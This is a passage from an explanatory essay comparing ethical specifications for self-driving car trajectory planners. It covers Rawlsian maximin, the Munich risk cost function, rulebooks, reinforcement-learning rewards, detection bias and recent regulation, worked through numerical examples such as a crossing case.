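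Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) gives a starker example. A car with one passenger can slow down and hit four pedestrians, which leaves each of them a 0.05 chance of survival, or swerve into a wall, which leaves the passenger a 0.01 chance. Anyone the car doesn't endanger has a 0.99 chance. Under the rule, the car hits the pedestrians because 0.05 is higher than 0.01. Slowing down causes about 3.8 expected deaths and swerving about 1.0. If the 0.05 and 0.01 chances were swapped, the car would swerve, although the expected deaths from each option would hardly change.

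Maximin also produces a surprising result if a designer weights survival by the years a person has left, an extension that Leben considers possible. Suppose the car must impose a 0.80 chance of death on either a 20-year-old with sixty years left or an 80-year-old with ten. Endangering the younger person leaves them 12 expected years and the older person 10, so the minimum is 10. Endangering the older person lowers the minimum to 2. Maximin chooses the option with the higher minimum, so it endangers the 20-year-old, while most people who want to count life-years want to protect the younger person.

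### Ties and the change to leximin

When two actions had the same lowest value, the original algorithm broke the tie by deleting every copy of that value and comparing what remained. In a trolley case where either one person or five people would certainly die, this removed every death from the comparison. Only unharmed people remained, so the algorithm chose at random.

In *Ethics for Robots*, Leben (2019) replaced this rule with leximin, which deletes only one copy of the tied value from each side. Four deaths then remain on one side and none on the other, so the car saves the five. He justified the change with a simpler example. If higher numbers are better, the original rule is indifferent between giving three people (1, 2, 2) and giving them (1, 1, 2), although the first is better for one person and worse for nobody. Leximin picks the first. It flips a coin only if the two lists contain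 the same numbers, such as (8, 6, 3) and (3, 8, 6).

Leximin fixes the textbook trolley case but makes little difference on a road, where two estimated probabilities will almost never be exactly equal. If one person would have a 0.010 chance of surviving being hit and each of five others a 0.011 chance, leximin still protects the one and hits the five. The gap between those estimates is probably much smaller than the error in them.

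### What people would choose behind the veil

Keeling (2017) argues in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* that we have reason to reject the Rawlsian rule. One of his doubts is about what the rule distributes. Rawls's parties distribute primary goods, which are things people want whatever else they want. Survival is a primary good, but a probability of survival is less obviously one. The parties seem to be choosing between gambles, which raises the question of whether maximin is a rational way to gamble.

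His argument draws on von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, including continuity, and an extreme case shows why continuity conflicts with maximin. Suppose a million and one people are at risk. One option gives each of them a 0.20 chance of death. The other gives one person a 0.21 chance and everyone else none. Maximin selects the first, which kills about 200,000 people, while the second will probably kill nobody. Someone who was equally likely to be any of these people would have a 20% chance of dying under the first option and a chance of about 1 in 5 million under the second. Adding more safe people to the second option would bring that chance as close to zero as we like, but maximin would still rank it below the first. Continuity implies that the second option must become preferable once the chance of being the person who faces the 0.21 risk is small enough.

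Rawlsians reply that the veil of ignorance hides almost everything about the parties, including how likely each is to be any particular person, so they cannot calculate the average chance of death. Leben also objects to Harsanyi's averaging because it allows many people's happiness to outweigh one person's suffering. He points out that any moral rule will have some counterintuitive results if a machine follows it consistently.

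None of this fully answers the case of the million and one. A veil that hides the odds of being each person but reveals each person's odds of survival seems to hide the very information that would defeat maximin. Someone could defend this as ensuring that nobody's claim disappears into an average. But that defense rests on respect for individual claims, so self-interested choice behind a veil no longer gives the rule independent support. It also matters how many people die in the counterintuitive results.

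Leben predicts that, over millions of interactions, a car that minimises total harm will have fewer collisions, while a Rawlsian car might have fewer fatal ones. Researchers could test this in simulation. The prediction could be true if total harm includes many minor injuries. But if harm means the chance of death and both cars' estimates are accurate, no rule can produce fewer expected deaths than minimising total harm.

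### The worst harm, however unlikely

Geisslinger and colleagues also cite Rawls for a maximin term, but theirs compares the greatest possible harm instead of the greatest risk. If *H*<sub>i</sub> is the severity of a possible collision for person *i*, the term is

$$J_M = \left(\max_i H_i\right)^{\gamma}$$

This term does not include the probability of the collision. In the crossing case, each of the three options might kill somebody, so the worst severity is always 1 and the options tie. The car's choice then depends entirely on the other terms.

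Geisslinger and colleagues include the term as a separate check on unlikely deaths, because multiplying probability by severity can make one equal to a likely minor injury. They recognise that ignoring probability exaggerates rare dangers, so they raise severity to the power *γ*, which is at least 1. If *γ* is 2, a severity of 0.5 falls to 0.25, but a severity of 1 remains 1.

The exponent *γ* may need to be very large. Suppose one trajectory has a 1% chance of hitting a cyclist with a severity of 0.44, and another has a 0.01% chance of hitting her with a severity of 0.90. Her risk is 0.0044 on the first and 0.00009 on the second, about 49 times lower. If *γ* is 1, the maximin term is 0.44 for the first trajectory and 0.90 for the second. If the only other person is a passenger who is safe either way, and the average, equality and maximin terms have equal weights, the car takes the first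 trajectory, which is far more dangerous for the cyclist. It switches to the second only when *γ* reaches about 48. A smaller weight on the maximin term would also help, but either change leaves the term with little influence in cases like this.

### The same people bearing the risk again and again

These rules compare people during one manoeuvre, but small differences in risk can add up to a serious inequality if they fall on the same kinds of people over years of driving. A rule that protects the worst-off person in each manoeuvre may not protect the people who are worst off over a year. For example, maximin will choose a 0.20 risk to a cyclist over a 0.21 risk to a passenger, even if the cyclist faces such risks every day and the passenger almost never does.

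In 2,000 simulated scenarios, Geisslinger and colleagues compared their planner with a selfish one, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. They looked at the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. Their planner kept its own car about as safe as the selfish planner did and put others at significantly lower risk, especially pedestrians and cyclists. Those two groups still faced higher risks because the same collision injures them more severely.

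The simulated crashes gave weaker support. Total harm to pedestrians and cyclists was similar under the selfish planner and the Munich one. The team attributes this to errors in its risk model and the small number of accidents. It compared complete planners, so the results do not show how much the equality term contributed.

Equal risk may be the wrong target for passengers and pedestrians. The equality term penalises a given gap in risk by the same amount, whichever of them is safer. A designer who accepts Berkey's suggestion that passengers should bear more of the risk could instead use a term that adds a penalty only when the pedestrian's risk is higher.

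Berkey also worries about inequality between richer and poorer drivers. He imagines self-driving cars that have 70% fewer accidents than ordinary cars, but whose crashes with ordinary cars kill the other car's occupants five times as often as their own. He finds this unacceptable if most self-driving passengers are wealthy, most other drivers are not, and companies could have shared the risk more evenly without increasing total harm.

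Crash records can hide such an inequality. In one of Berkey's examples, a self-driving SUV avoids a stopped car by cutting across the path of an oncoming truck. The SUV's occupant has about a 90% chance of escaping injury. But there is a 70% chance that the truck swerves into the stopped car. If it does, there is a 90% chance that both people inside die, so the expected number of deaths is about 1.26. The SUV may never touch another vehicle, so a company that studied only collisions involving its own cars could miss these deaths.

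Leben discusses an objection from Jesse Kirkpatrick, who argued in *Slate* in 2016 that crash software could penalise motorcyclists for wearing helmets and so discourage helmet use. Kirkpatrick cited US government figures that helmets reduce deaths by 22 to 42 per cent. Suppose a car must hit one of two riders, only one of whom wears a helmet, and the chance of death is 0.50 without a helmet and 0.35 with one. A car that minimises deaths would hit the rider with the helmet, as would a car that uses Leben's rule or the equality term.

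Leben replies convincingly that nobody will stop wearing a helmet for this reason, because such choices are extremely rare and helmets help in ordinary crashes. He also replies that the software doesn't target anyone, since its goal is only to raise the lowest chance of survival. But the careful rider objects that her precaution exposes her to more risk, and that is true whatever the software's goal. A designer could instead score both riders as if neither wore a helmet and let the car choose at random. Expected deaths would rise from 0.35 to 0.425, and people could reasonably disagree about whether the fairness is worth the increase.

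### People the car fails to detect

A planner can share risk only among the people its software has detected. Suppose the software misses the person on the pavement in the crossing case, who has a 0.30 chance of dying if the car swerves. The planner would then calculate that swerving causes no expected deaths, creates no inequality and puts nobody at risk, so minimising deaths, the equality term and both versions of maximin would all favour swerving.

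The risk model that Geisslinger and colleagues use accounts for uncertainty about where detected road users will go, but not about whether the sensors have detected everyone. They warn that any bias in the model automatically affects the planner's ethical decisions. Leben expected better sensors to make unseen objects "a negligible concern". Fairness requires this to be true for every group of people, but Hölzer notes that current systems are worse at detecting small people, such as children.

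A small difference in detection rates can produce a large difference in risk. In an invented example, a car misses 1% of adults and 3% of children on the pavement, and brakes in its lane whenever it detects someone there. In 100,000 situations like the crossing case, it would miss 1,000 people if all were adults and 3,000 if all were children. If it swerved onto the pavement each time it missed someone, about 300 of the adults or 900 of the children would die. The children's risk is three times as high, even though the utility function gives adults and children the same weight.

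Late detection can also be dangerous. A car travelling at 14 m/s (about 50 km/h) that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs 21 metres to stop. If it detects a pedestrian 21 metres ahead, it stops just in time. If it detects the same pedestrian half a second later, it has only 7 metres left to brake after reacting and hits them at about 9.9 m/s. On the invented injury curve used earlier, that is roughly a 0.44 chance of serious injury or worse.

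Changing the weights in the utility function cannot protect someone the car has not detected. Engineers can make the detector more sensitive, but this causes more false alarms, and braking for people who aren't there can cause rear-end collisions. They can also program the car to slow down near schools and parked vehicles, where a missed or late detection is more likely to be fatal.

An average miss rate can hide the problem. If 5% of pedestrians are children, the invented detector misses 1.1% of all pedestrians, which is almost the same as its rate for adults. A company therefore has to measure detection separately for children and for any other group its software may miss more often. These tests don't require the car to weigh lives by age, which Germany's ethics commission rejected. Equal miss rates alone would be a poor target, because a company could also achieve them by missing 3% of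 adults.

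## How the parts are combined into one function

Most planners measure several of these things, so a designer has to decide how to combine the measurements. If the planner adds them, a large enough gain on one can make up for a loss on another, whereas ranking them means that no gain on a lower one can make up for a loss on a higher one. The Munich planner first sorts the trajectories into ranked levels and then adds its ethical terms together.

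### The Munich planner as a whole

Geisslinger and colleagues built a planner that sorts trajectories into four validity levels. From lowest to highest, the levels hold trajectories that the car can't physically drive, trajectories whose planned path ends in a collision, trajectories whose risk exceeds a limit called the maximum acceptable risk, and valid trajectories. The planner compares costs only within the highest level that contains any trajectories.

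The cost of a valid trajectory is a weighted sum of risk, mobility and comfort. If no trajectory is valid, only risk counts. In the corrected version in Geisslinger's thesis, the risk part is

$$J_{\text{risk}} = w_B\,\bar{R} + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - \frac{w_B}{n}\sum_i r_i R_i$$

Here *R̄* is the average risk of the *n* road users, *J*<sub>E</sub> is the equality term, *J*<sub>M</sub> is the greatest possible harm, regardless of its probability, and *r*<sub>i</sub> is each person's responsibility discount.

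The function limits risk because delay can outweigh danger in a plain sum. Geisslinger simulated a car behind a slow scooter on a country road with heavy oncoming traffic. Without a limit, the car's mobility cost grew as it fell further below its target speed, until overtaking had the lowest total cost. With a limit of 1 in 10 million, every overtaking trajectory became invalid and the car stayed behind the scooter, although it had no rule about scooters or passing distances. This result depends on the planner looking two seconds ahead. With a horizon of one second, it can't assess the danger of overtaking properly and may start a manoeuvre it should have avoided.

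In the crossing case, all three options far exceed any such limit, so mobility and comfort don't affect the choice and the limit doesn't help to choose among the options. The level below could matter more, because the swerve into the barrier is a planned collision. If the software classifies it as one but classifies braking as merely too risky, the planner rejects the barrier without comparing the passenger's risk with anyone else's.

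If all three options do reach the cost function, and it has equal weights and no responsibility term, the car swerves to the pavement because that option has the lowest score (0.225, against 0.233 for braking and 0.263 for the barrier). The car would brake instead if the responsibility discount for the crossers were more than about 0.083, or if the equality term had more than 1.5 times the weight of the average.

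Even this threshold of 1.5 depends on who else is nearby. The table adds onlookers who are perfectly safe whatever the car does.

| People in the scene | Equality term for braking | Equality term for the pavement | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.133 | 0.150 | Brakes if the equality weight is above 1.5 |
| 5 | 0.120 | 0.120 | Swerves to the pavement at any weight |
| 6 | 0.107 | 0.100 | Swerves to the pavement at any weight |

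With even one onlooker at a bus stop, the equality term never protects the person on the pavement, which is hard to justify morally. Geisslinger's own way of counting has a similar effect. He enters the car's risk separately for each road user it might hit, because its combined risk would look too high compared with everyone else's. The three pedestrians and the car then produce six risks, as in the bottom row.

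### What the simulations found

For his thesis, Geisslinger ran the 2,000 scenarios with weights taken from an online survey: 0.53 for the average, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for the greatest possible harm. He also ran planners that each used only one of these terms. The table gives the total severity of all the simulated crashes. The other road users include pedestrians and cyclists.

| Planner | Harm to own car | Harm to others | Harm to pedestrians and cyclists | Total harm |
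|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Greatest possible harm only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| All three, with survey weights | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Selfish (own risk only) | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Standard (ignores risk) | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

Compared with the selfish planner, the combined one more than halved the harm to pedestrians and cyclists and raised the harm to its own car by about 6%. But minimising average risk alone had almost the same effect. Adding the other two terms lowered the harm to pedestrians and cyclists by only 0.08 and raised total harm by 0.31. Using the equality term alone protected pedestrians and cyclists best, but caused much more harm to the car's own occupants. A planner based only on the greatest possible harm did hardly better than one that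 left risk out altogether.

Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from counting other people's risk at all, and little from the particular mix of principles. Even that conclusion is tentative, because in the earlier test with equal weights, the selfish planner harmed pedestrians and cyclists about as much as the combined one did. Either the weights matter a great deal or the totals rest on too few crashes to be reliable.

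The scenarios are also unlike ordinary traffic. Their designers made many of them critical, and the winning programs in a 2023 competition on the same platform solved only 36% in one phase and 50% in the other. The other vehicles followed fixed paths, so a car behind could run into the self-driving car without braking. Only the self-driving car could hit walls and road edges, which inflated its share of the harm.

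The limit on risk had a clearer effect than the mixture of terms. Adding a limit of 1 in 1,000 to the combined planner reduced total harm from 15.21 to 14.13, and a limit of 1 in 100,000 reduced it to 12.00. But tightening the limit to 1 in a million raised harm to 12.73. Geisslinger attributes this rise to the traffic, which doesn't respond to the car and may hit it if it is slow or stationary. The rule may also contribute, because it treats all trajectories above the limit as equally invalid, however far above it they are. A limit that can rarely be met therefore gives the planner little guidance.

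Nobody had used this planner in a real car when Geisslinger finished the thesis. His prototype took about 2.7 milliseconds per trajectory on one core of a laptop processor, plus about 107 milliseconds for forecasts, so comparing 250 trajectories took well over the tenth of a second available. Faster code could fix this. Estimating risks took nearly all the extra time, and combining them into an ethical cost took about 0.1% of it.

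### When the principles disagree

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised the planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, which appeared in the same journal as the planner. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, they object that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that the principles can directly conflict in some scenarios.

The maximin term shows why context might matter. Rawls proposed maximin for the basic rules of a society, in which people live their whole lives. His argument gives little support to applying it to the worst injury one collision might cause.

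Geisslinger's thesis gives examples in which the principles conflict. In one, the first option gives one person a 50% chance of the worst possible harm and leaves another person safe, while the second gives both a 50% chance of a harm of 0.6. The first option has the lower average risk, but the second is better under the equality and maximin principles. Geisslinger also compared the trajectories that each principle would select in the simulations. They were usually close together, but in some scenarios they were more than 10 metres apart after two seconds.

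Geisslinger gives such conflicts as the reason for combining principles, since each one alone sometimes leads to a choice that most people would reject. This is a fair answer to the objection that conflict makes the principles useless, because most people hold moral principles that sometimes conflict. But it doesn't explain why the principles should be added together, which requires a common scale. In the simulations, the car's own average risk was about 0.00003, while the severity of a possible crash can be as high as 1. Geisslinger uses the exponent *γ* to bring the two into a similar range, so a weight of 0.35 on the greatest possible harm means little unless we also know *γ*.

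*A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) reports the related criticism that ethical planners don't make clear how designers select the principles, how the software resolves conflicts, or how the results fit the law and public expectations. The Munich team published its code and formulas, so anyone can check how its planner resolves a conflict, but the reasons for resolving it that way are harder to find.

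Tolksdorf and colleagues add their own objection that the planner ignores differences between the two parties to a collision. This seems wrong about severity, because the injury model accounts for each party's mass and protection. But it is right about uncertainty, because the planner forecasts what other people will do without considering how well they can predict the car.

### Ranked rules

A designer who doubts that principles can be traded off against each other can rank them instead. Andrea Censi and colleagues at the self-driving company nuTonomy proposed a general method for this in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). Each rule in a rulebook scores a trajectory by how badly the trajectory breaks that rule. One trajectory is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-ranked rule.

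Three rules are enough to produce every possible answer to the crossing case, depending on their order.

| Order of the rules, highest first | Choice |
|---|---|
| Minimise expected deaths; don't steer danger at people outside the car; stay in lane | Pavement |
| Don't steer danger at people outside the car; minimise expected deaths; stay in lane | Barrier |
| Don't steer danger at people outside the car; stay in lane; minimise expected deaths | Brake |

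A rulebook can also leave two rules unranked. Suppose the ban on steering danger at people outside the car comes first, followed by two unranked rules, one protecting the passenger and the other protecting everyone else. Braking is worse for the crossers and the barrier is worse for the passenger, so the rulebook neither ranks one option above the other nor treats them as equal. The car still has to act, but the missing ranking makes it obvious that nobody has settled the question. A weighted sum would always return an answer, even if someone had chosen the weights carelessly.

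Strict ranking lets a tiny difference on a high-ranked rule override everything below it. Treating small differences as ties prevents this, but it can leave the planner with no best option because each trajectory loses to another. Suppose the planner ranks risk above delay and ignores differences in risk of less than 0.01. Trajectory A has no risk and a delay of 20 seconds, B has a risk of 0.006 and a delay of 10 seconds, and C has a risk of 0.012 and no delay. B beats A because their risks count as equal and B is faster. C beats B for the same reason. But A beats C because their risks differ by more than 0.01. Sorting risks into fixed bands avoids this cycle, but then two nearly identical risks on either side of a boundary count as different, and the planner will accept any delay to get the lower one.

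### Costs and constraints together

In *Incorporating Ethical Considerations into Automated Vehicle Control*, Sarah Thornton and colleagues (2017) used model predictive control, which repeatedly calculates the steering and braking with the lowest cost over a short time horizon, subject to constraints. They put considerations that consequentialists would trade off into the cost and treated deontological duties as constraints.

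In the crossing case, a limit of 1 in 1,000 on each person's chance of death would rule out every option. To avoid this, engineers commonly use soft constraints, which let the car choose an option that breaks the limit but subtract a large penalty from that option's utility.

The car's choice can depend on how the penalty for exceeding the risk limit is calculated. Suppose the penalty is proportional to each person's risk above the limit. Braking exceeds the limit by 0.199 for each of two people, or 0.398 in total. Swerving to the pavement exceeds it by 0.299 and swerving to the barrier by 0.349, so the car swerves to the pavement. If the planner squares each excess before adding, the totals are 0.079 for braking, 0.089 for the pavement and 0.122 for the barrier, so the car brakes. Engineers often prefer squared penalties because they are smooth and easy to minimise. In this case, squaring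 also gives priority to whoever is in the most danger, so an engineer could make a moral choice without noticing.

### A planner that learns from risk

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, took the Munich terms for average risk, equality and greatest possible harm and used them to train a driving agent called EthicAR. They left out the responsibility term. EthicAR learns by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions in a simulator and gradually favours those that earn more reward. The reward covers ordinary driving, such as keeping to a suitable speed and reaching the destination. The ethical terms form a separate cost, and the agent has to keep its expected total, *D*, below a limit, *η*, while earning as much reward, *J*, as it can. Training looks for a policy *π* that solves

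$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\big[\,J(\pi) - \lambda\,(D(\pi) - \eta)\,\big]$$

The number *λ* is the weight that converts risk into units of reward. It rises during training if the agent exceeds the risk limit and falls if the agent stays below it. The designer therefore chooses an acceptable level of risk, instead of choosing a weight and finding out later how much risk the car takes, as in a weighted sum. Unlike the Munich limit, which applies to every trajectory, this limit applies to the average over many drives, so an agent could meet it while occasionally taking a large risk.

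Dangerous moments are rare in recorded traffic, so an agent that learned from all moments equally would learn little about the dangerous ones. Li and Okhrin made the training software replay the most informative moments more often. They trained the agent on 1,300 scenarios recorded on American roads and tested it on 75 others. The table gives average risks with a cost limit of 0.6.

| What the training considered | Risk to own car | Risk to others |
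|---|---|---|
| Driving reward only | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Reward, with a limit on the car's own risk | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Reward, with a limit on the ethical cost | 0.029 | 0.071 |

EthicAR also stayed behind a cyclist on a two-way road with a queue of oncoming traffic, where the agent trained only on reward tried to squeeze past.

Li and Okhrin conclude that considering other people also makes the car itself safer, because traffic is interactive. Their results support this at two of the three cost limits they tried. At the loosest limit, 1.0, the selfish agent had a lower risk to itself than the ethical agent, 0.025 against 0.031. The comparison may also favour the ethical agent, because the selfish cost has one term and the ethical cost has three, so the same limit probably restrains the selfish agent less.

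The differences are also uncertain, since the average risk to others under EthicAR was 0.071 with a spread of 0.074. In a version without memory of earlier moments, the ethical agent imposed more risk on others (0.213) than the selfish one (0.158). Including the right terms in a cost function therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn to reduce them.

### How many crashes would a reward accept?

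Bradley Knox and colleagues, in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), proposed eight simple checks for reward functions and found flaws in nearly all the published functions they examined. One check is to calculate how often a car could crash before the reward function rated its driving no better than staying parked. A reasonable person would set that rate very low.

The check is easy to apply to Li and Okhrin's driving reward. Arriving earns 25 points, hitting a pedestrian or cyclist costs 15, and hitting another vehicle costs 10. A parked car scores zero, because it earns nothing for speed or progress. Counting only these rewards for how a trip ends, driving and staying parked are equally good when the chance *p* of hitting a pedestrian satisfies

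$$25(1-p) - 15p = 0, \qquad p = 0.625$$

A car that hit a pedestrian on 62 trips out of 100 would therefore score better than one that never set off. Training wouldn't normally produce such a car, because one that arrived safely every time would score higher. But the same scoring can also favour the riskier car in more realistic cases. A car that never hits anyone but gives up on one trip in ten averages 22.5 points, while one that always keeps going but hits a pedestrian on one trip in twenty averages 23.

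The human rate that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues cite is about one fatal accident in 4 million 15-minute trips. The penalty for a fatal crash would have to be about 100 million points, instead of 15, to make driving at that rate only just worthwhile. Training with such a large penalty would be difficult because the agent would almost never encounter it. This is a good reason to handle risk with a separate limit. Li and Okhrin do this, so the check on their reward alone doesn't show that EthicAR would accept so many crashes.

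The reward has some odd priorities. It deducts 15 points for leaving the road, as many as for hitting a pedestrian and more than for hitting another vehicle. In the crossing case, both swerves take the car off the road and are certain to lose 15 points. Braking can't score worse than that and will score better if the car stops in time. Braking is therefore the best choice under this reward, but mainly because leaving the road is penalised regardless of where the pedestrians are standing.

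### What driving companies disclose

Companies that operate self-driving cars publish very little about how they trade one person's risk against another's. Geisslinger notes that Waymo and Cruise reported on their safety concepts, largely voluntarily. Such reports mostly cover how a company designs and tests its cars. Mobileye published the formulas of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, and Censi and colleagues wrote that nuTonomy used rulebooks on its cars. Both publications show how a company can structure its rules, but not how a production car would choose between the crossers, the bystander and the passenger.

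The question has become harder to answer as companies have replaced hand-written rules with neural networks. According to Tesla's release notes for version 12 of its driver-assistance software, which reached customers in 2024, a single network trained on millions of video clips replaced more than 300,000 lines of code for city streets. A network trained this way may contain no number for how heavily to weigh a cyclist's risk. It learns how much room to leave by imitating the drivers in the clips, so the company specifies values partly by choosing which clips to use. Researchers at Waymo found in 2022 that imitation worked better when they combined it with reinforcement learning that penalised collisions and leaving the road. Their paper doesn't establish what Waymo's passenger cars use.

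Geisslinger thinks regulators could require companies to disclose their software, but that this would work only for software people can interpret. As an alternative, he proposes testing the car's behaviour in a library of scenarios where ethical principles conflict, which requires no access to the code.

Such tests could estimate the weights implicit in a learned system's choices. Suppose a simulated car can move away from a cyclist only by moving closer to a truck. If it stops where moving further would cut the cyclist's risk by 0.001 but raise the passenger's by 0.0005, it is giving the passenger's risk twice as much weight. Testers would have to repeat this in many situations, because the weights may differ between them. They would also need an independent estimate of the risks, because a car that underestimates the danger to the cyclist can appear to give that danger less weight.

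### The crossing case under each specification

The table shows which option each specification selects, using the original four people. Everyone's risk counts equally unless a row mentions a weight or discount.

| Specification | Option |
|---|---|
| Fewest expected deaths | Pavement |
| Least harm compared with braking as the default | Brake |
| Passenger's risk at half weight | Barrier |
| Passenger's risk at double weight | Pavement |
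| Responsibility discount of 0.5 for the crossers | Brake |
| Weight of 1.5 on danger steered at people outside the car | Barrier |
| Weight of 1.5 on danger steered at anyone, including the passenger | Brake |
| No swerving at people outside the car, then fewest expected deaths | Barrier |
| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | Brake |
| Lowest risk for whoever is most at risk (maximin) | Brake |
| Equal chances for all four people | A lottery between all three |
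| Munich cost function, equal weights, no responsibility term | Pavement |
| The same, with the equality weight doubled | Brake |
| The same, with equal weights and a discount of 0.1 for the crossers | Brake |
| Soft limit on each person's risk, proportional penalty | Pavement |
| Soft limit on each person's risk, squared penalty | Brake |
| Li and Okhrin's driving reward, without the ethical cost | Brake |

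## Who decides the weights

Legislators could choose between these specifications, or engineers could take the values from public opinion or from judgements people make while training the software. Some philosophers would leave the choice to each car's owner.

### What the law settles

A law could set a weight, such as how much a passenger's risk counts relative to a pedestrian's. It could also forbid the software from using certain facts about people, or require a level of safety and leave the utility function to the manufacturer. None of the official texts in the table sets a weight.

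| Text | Status | Effect on the utility function |
|---|---|---|
| German ethics code | Advice, 2017 | Bans personal attributes as inputs and ranks life above property |
| EU expert group's recommendations | Advice, 2020 | Aim at a fair spread of risk between kinds of road user |
| German Road Traffic Act, section 1e | Law, 2021 | Bans weighting by personal characteristics and puts human life first |
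| Chinese ethics guidelines | Guidance, July 2025 | Put human life first and call for the least harm to people |
| UK statement of safety principles | Draft, June 2026 | Sets a safety level and a loose limit on shifting risk between groups |
| UN Regulation 185 | Adopted June 2026 | Sets a safety level |

The German code has 20 rules, including the ban on distinguishing between people by age or sex. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the code also puts human life before property. The ninth rule forbids setting victims off against one another, though it allows general programming that reduces the number of people injured. Under the same rule, people who take part in creating a traffic risk may not sacrifice those who don't. In the crossing case, this seems to protect the person on the pavement, but it doesn't settle whether the car should brake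 or hit the barrier, because the crossers and the passenger arguably all helped to create the risk.

The code was only advice, but in 2021 the German parliament made part of it law. The Road Traffic Act's clause on unavoidable harm, as Hölzer summarises it, applies when a car has to damage one legally protected interest or another. The car's system must consider how important each interest is and give human life the highest priority. If it can only choose between human lives, it may not weight them by personal characteristics.

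It's unclear whether this clause would allow a responsibility discount. Crossing on red is an action, so it may not be a personal characteristic the way age is. The answer matters because even a small discount for the crossers can make the Munich planner brake instead of swerving to the pavement.

In 2020 the European Commission's expert group (Bonnefon, Černý and colleagues) paid less attention to crashes and recommended judging cars by how they spread risk over all their driving. The group thought that a car's behaviour in an unavoidable crash could be acceptable if it followed from a fair spread of risk, but it left others to quantify fairness between kinds of road user.

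China's science ministry released its guidelines on 23 July 2025. *Navigating Ethical Course of Driving Automation* (Wang, 2025) reports that they call for the least possible harm to humans in unavoidable accidents and warn about algorithmic discrimination. *New guidelines pave the way for ethical automated driving* (Li, 2025) reports that the priority on human life covers people inside and outside the vehicle. This makes it hard to defend a car that always puts its passenger first, but it doesn't require equal weights for passengers and people outside. Separate mandatory safety standards are planned for 1 July 2027, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China drafts mandatory safety standards for autonomous driving systems*.

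### Safety levels and who gets the benefit

British and international regulators have focused on how safe a car must be overall. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. GlobalAutoRegs lists it as Regulation 185. According to UN News (2026), under the regulation a car must drive at least as well as a competent human driver, and its maker must run an audited safety management system and monitor the car's performance on the road. This standard doesn't determine what the car should do in the crossing case, because a competent driver might either brake or hit the barrier.

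The UK plans to use a similar standard. In *Automated vehicles* (2026), the Department for Transport published ten draft principles for deciding whether a self-driving vehicle may use British roads. The vehicles must be as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a phrase from the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. In *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, CMS expects the full system to be in place in the second half of 2027.

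Even choosing a safety level requires a value judgement. In 2022 the law reform bodies for England and Wales and for Scotland set out three options: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and the average driver. The average driver is a low standard because the average includes drunk and distracted people. The second option depends on responsibility, so a car could meet it while failing to avoid crashes that other people cause. When an earlier government proposed the competent and careful driver as the standard, 56% of respondents agreed and 39% did not.

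The sixth draft principle comes closest to addressing weights. Under it, vehicles should minimise risk to occupants and other road users while "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users." The table uses invented numbers of deaths per year to show how this might work.

| Who is driving | Occupants killed | Pedestrians killed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 100 | 100 | 200 |
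| Fleet A | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Fleet B | 15 | 65 | 80 |
| Fleet C | 10 | 110 | 120 |

All three fleets are much safer overall than human drivers. The sixth principle would probably exclude fleet C, because C kills more pedestrians than human drivers do. But the principle is about increases in risk, and fleets A and B both reduce the risk to everyone. It therefore gives a regulator no clear reason to prefer A to B, although B's software may give its passengers' safety several times as much weight.

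The department decided against a numerical target because early deployments in Britain will be too small to show whether a company has met one. It cites Waymo research on 56.7 million miles driven in the United States without a human at the wheel. Waymo claims 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers would have had, and 82% fewer with cyclists. Such figures can show that a group has become less safe, but not what the car would do if it had to choose between a cyclist and its passenger, because many different weights could produce the same totals. The department also left explainability out of the principles and expects other parts of the system to deal with it.

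Lawmakers therefore still have to make most of the decision, and some philosophers think it is theirs to make. In *Do Automated Vehicles Face Moral Dilemmas?*, Rodríguez-Alcázar, Bermejo-Luque and Molina-Pérez call a question moral when a person asks how far to put other people's interests before her own, and political when a community asks what to do about its ends, given the means it has. They argue that the trade-offs in software for a whole country's cars are political, so each community should rank its own goals.

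This account explains why a company's private moral convictions are a poor basis for public rules, but it is less helpful to people whose interests the community neglects. On this account, politics is good when it succeeds in promoting the ends a community has chosen. If a town ranks fast traffic above safe walking, a pedestrian there would seem to have no political complaint about a car that follows the ranking, though she could still have a moral one.

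### What the Moral Machine measured

The largest attempt to find out what the public wants is the Moral Machine, the MIT website that framed each dilemma as one car's choice. Edmond Awad and colleagues published its main results in *Nature* in 2018, based on about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Visitors chose between two outcomes of a brake failure. Each session had 13 dilemmas. One was random, and the other 12 tested preferences about age, sex, fitness, social status, species and the number of lives. The dilemmas also varied in whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve.

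Because the software varied these features at random, the researchers could estimate the effect of each one separately. If people save the larger group in 75% of dilemmas and the smaller group in 25%, the effect of group size is 0.75 − 0.25, or 0.5. The three largest effects favoured people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. People also tended to save those crossing legally. Preferences for pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course over swerving were much weaker, although a designer would need these preferences to set the weights *w* and *k*.

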